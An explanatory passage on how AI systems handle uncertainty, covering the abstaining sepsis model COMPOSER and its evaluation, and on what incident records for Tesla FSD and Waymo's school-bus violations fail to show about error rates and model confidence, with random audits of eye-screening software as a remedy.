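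Another sepsis model, COMPOSER, is designed to abstain when it meets unfamiliar data. It uses conformal prediction to compare each new patient's data with examples from training (Shashikumar and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). If the data are too different, for instance because measurements are missing or wrong, the model labels the case indeterminate instead of giving a risk.

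The University of California San Diego introduced the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after that date. After the introduction, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), and staff completed the recommended treatment steps more often.

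This is some of the best evidence that a model with a built-in option to abstain can work in routine care. But the study did not assign patients at random, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the benefit. It also compared COMPOSER with having no such model, not with a version that never abstains, so the benefit may come mostly from good predictions and alerts that nurses act on, rather than from abstaining.

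### What case records leave out

Crash reports can't show how often a warning system works. Suppose cars with FSD meet blinding glare 10,000 times, and nine crashes happen without a timely warning. The software might have warned in time in 9,900 cases (99%), with drivers noticing the danger unaided in all but 9 of the other 100. Or it might have warned in time in only 100 cases (1%), with more alert drivers noticing the danger in all but 9 of the other 9,900.

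Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many times the error could have occurred. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, the 24 violations in Austin could be 2.4% of 1,000 encounters or 0.024% of 100,000. Total mileage is a poor substitute, because a car that drives mostly at night rarely encounters a school bus.

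Comparisons with human drivers require the same information about them. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on the morning of January 12, but that was a single stop, which investigators chose because of the Waymo car. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give those rates.

The public records also contain little about the models' uncertainty at the time. The Tempe report is unusual in listing how the software classified Herzberg from moment to moment. In Austin, the car sent a question to confirm whether signals were active, but the question doesn't show what probability the software had assigned to that. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep technical details confidential, and some answers are blank in the public version of Waymo's response to another inquiry. Outsiders therefore usually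 can't tell whether a model was confidently wrong or whether it was uncertain and the car didn't act on the uncertainty. Engineers need a better model or more relevant data to fix the first problem, and a different threshold or planner to fix the second.

Random checks of ordinary cases can supply the missing rates. Google's eye-screening software had screened about 600,000 people in India by 2023. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant et al., 2025) reports a check in which experts graded the photographs of a sample of roughly 1% of them, whether or not anyone had complained. The software's sensitivity for severe disease was about 97% and its specificity about 96%. A robotaxi company could likewise review a random sample of its encounters with school buses and record the software's confidence in each one.
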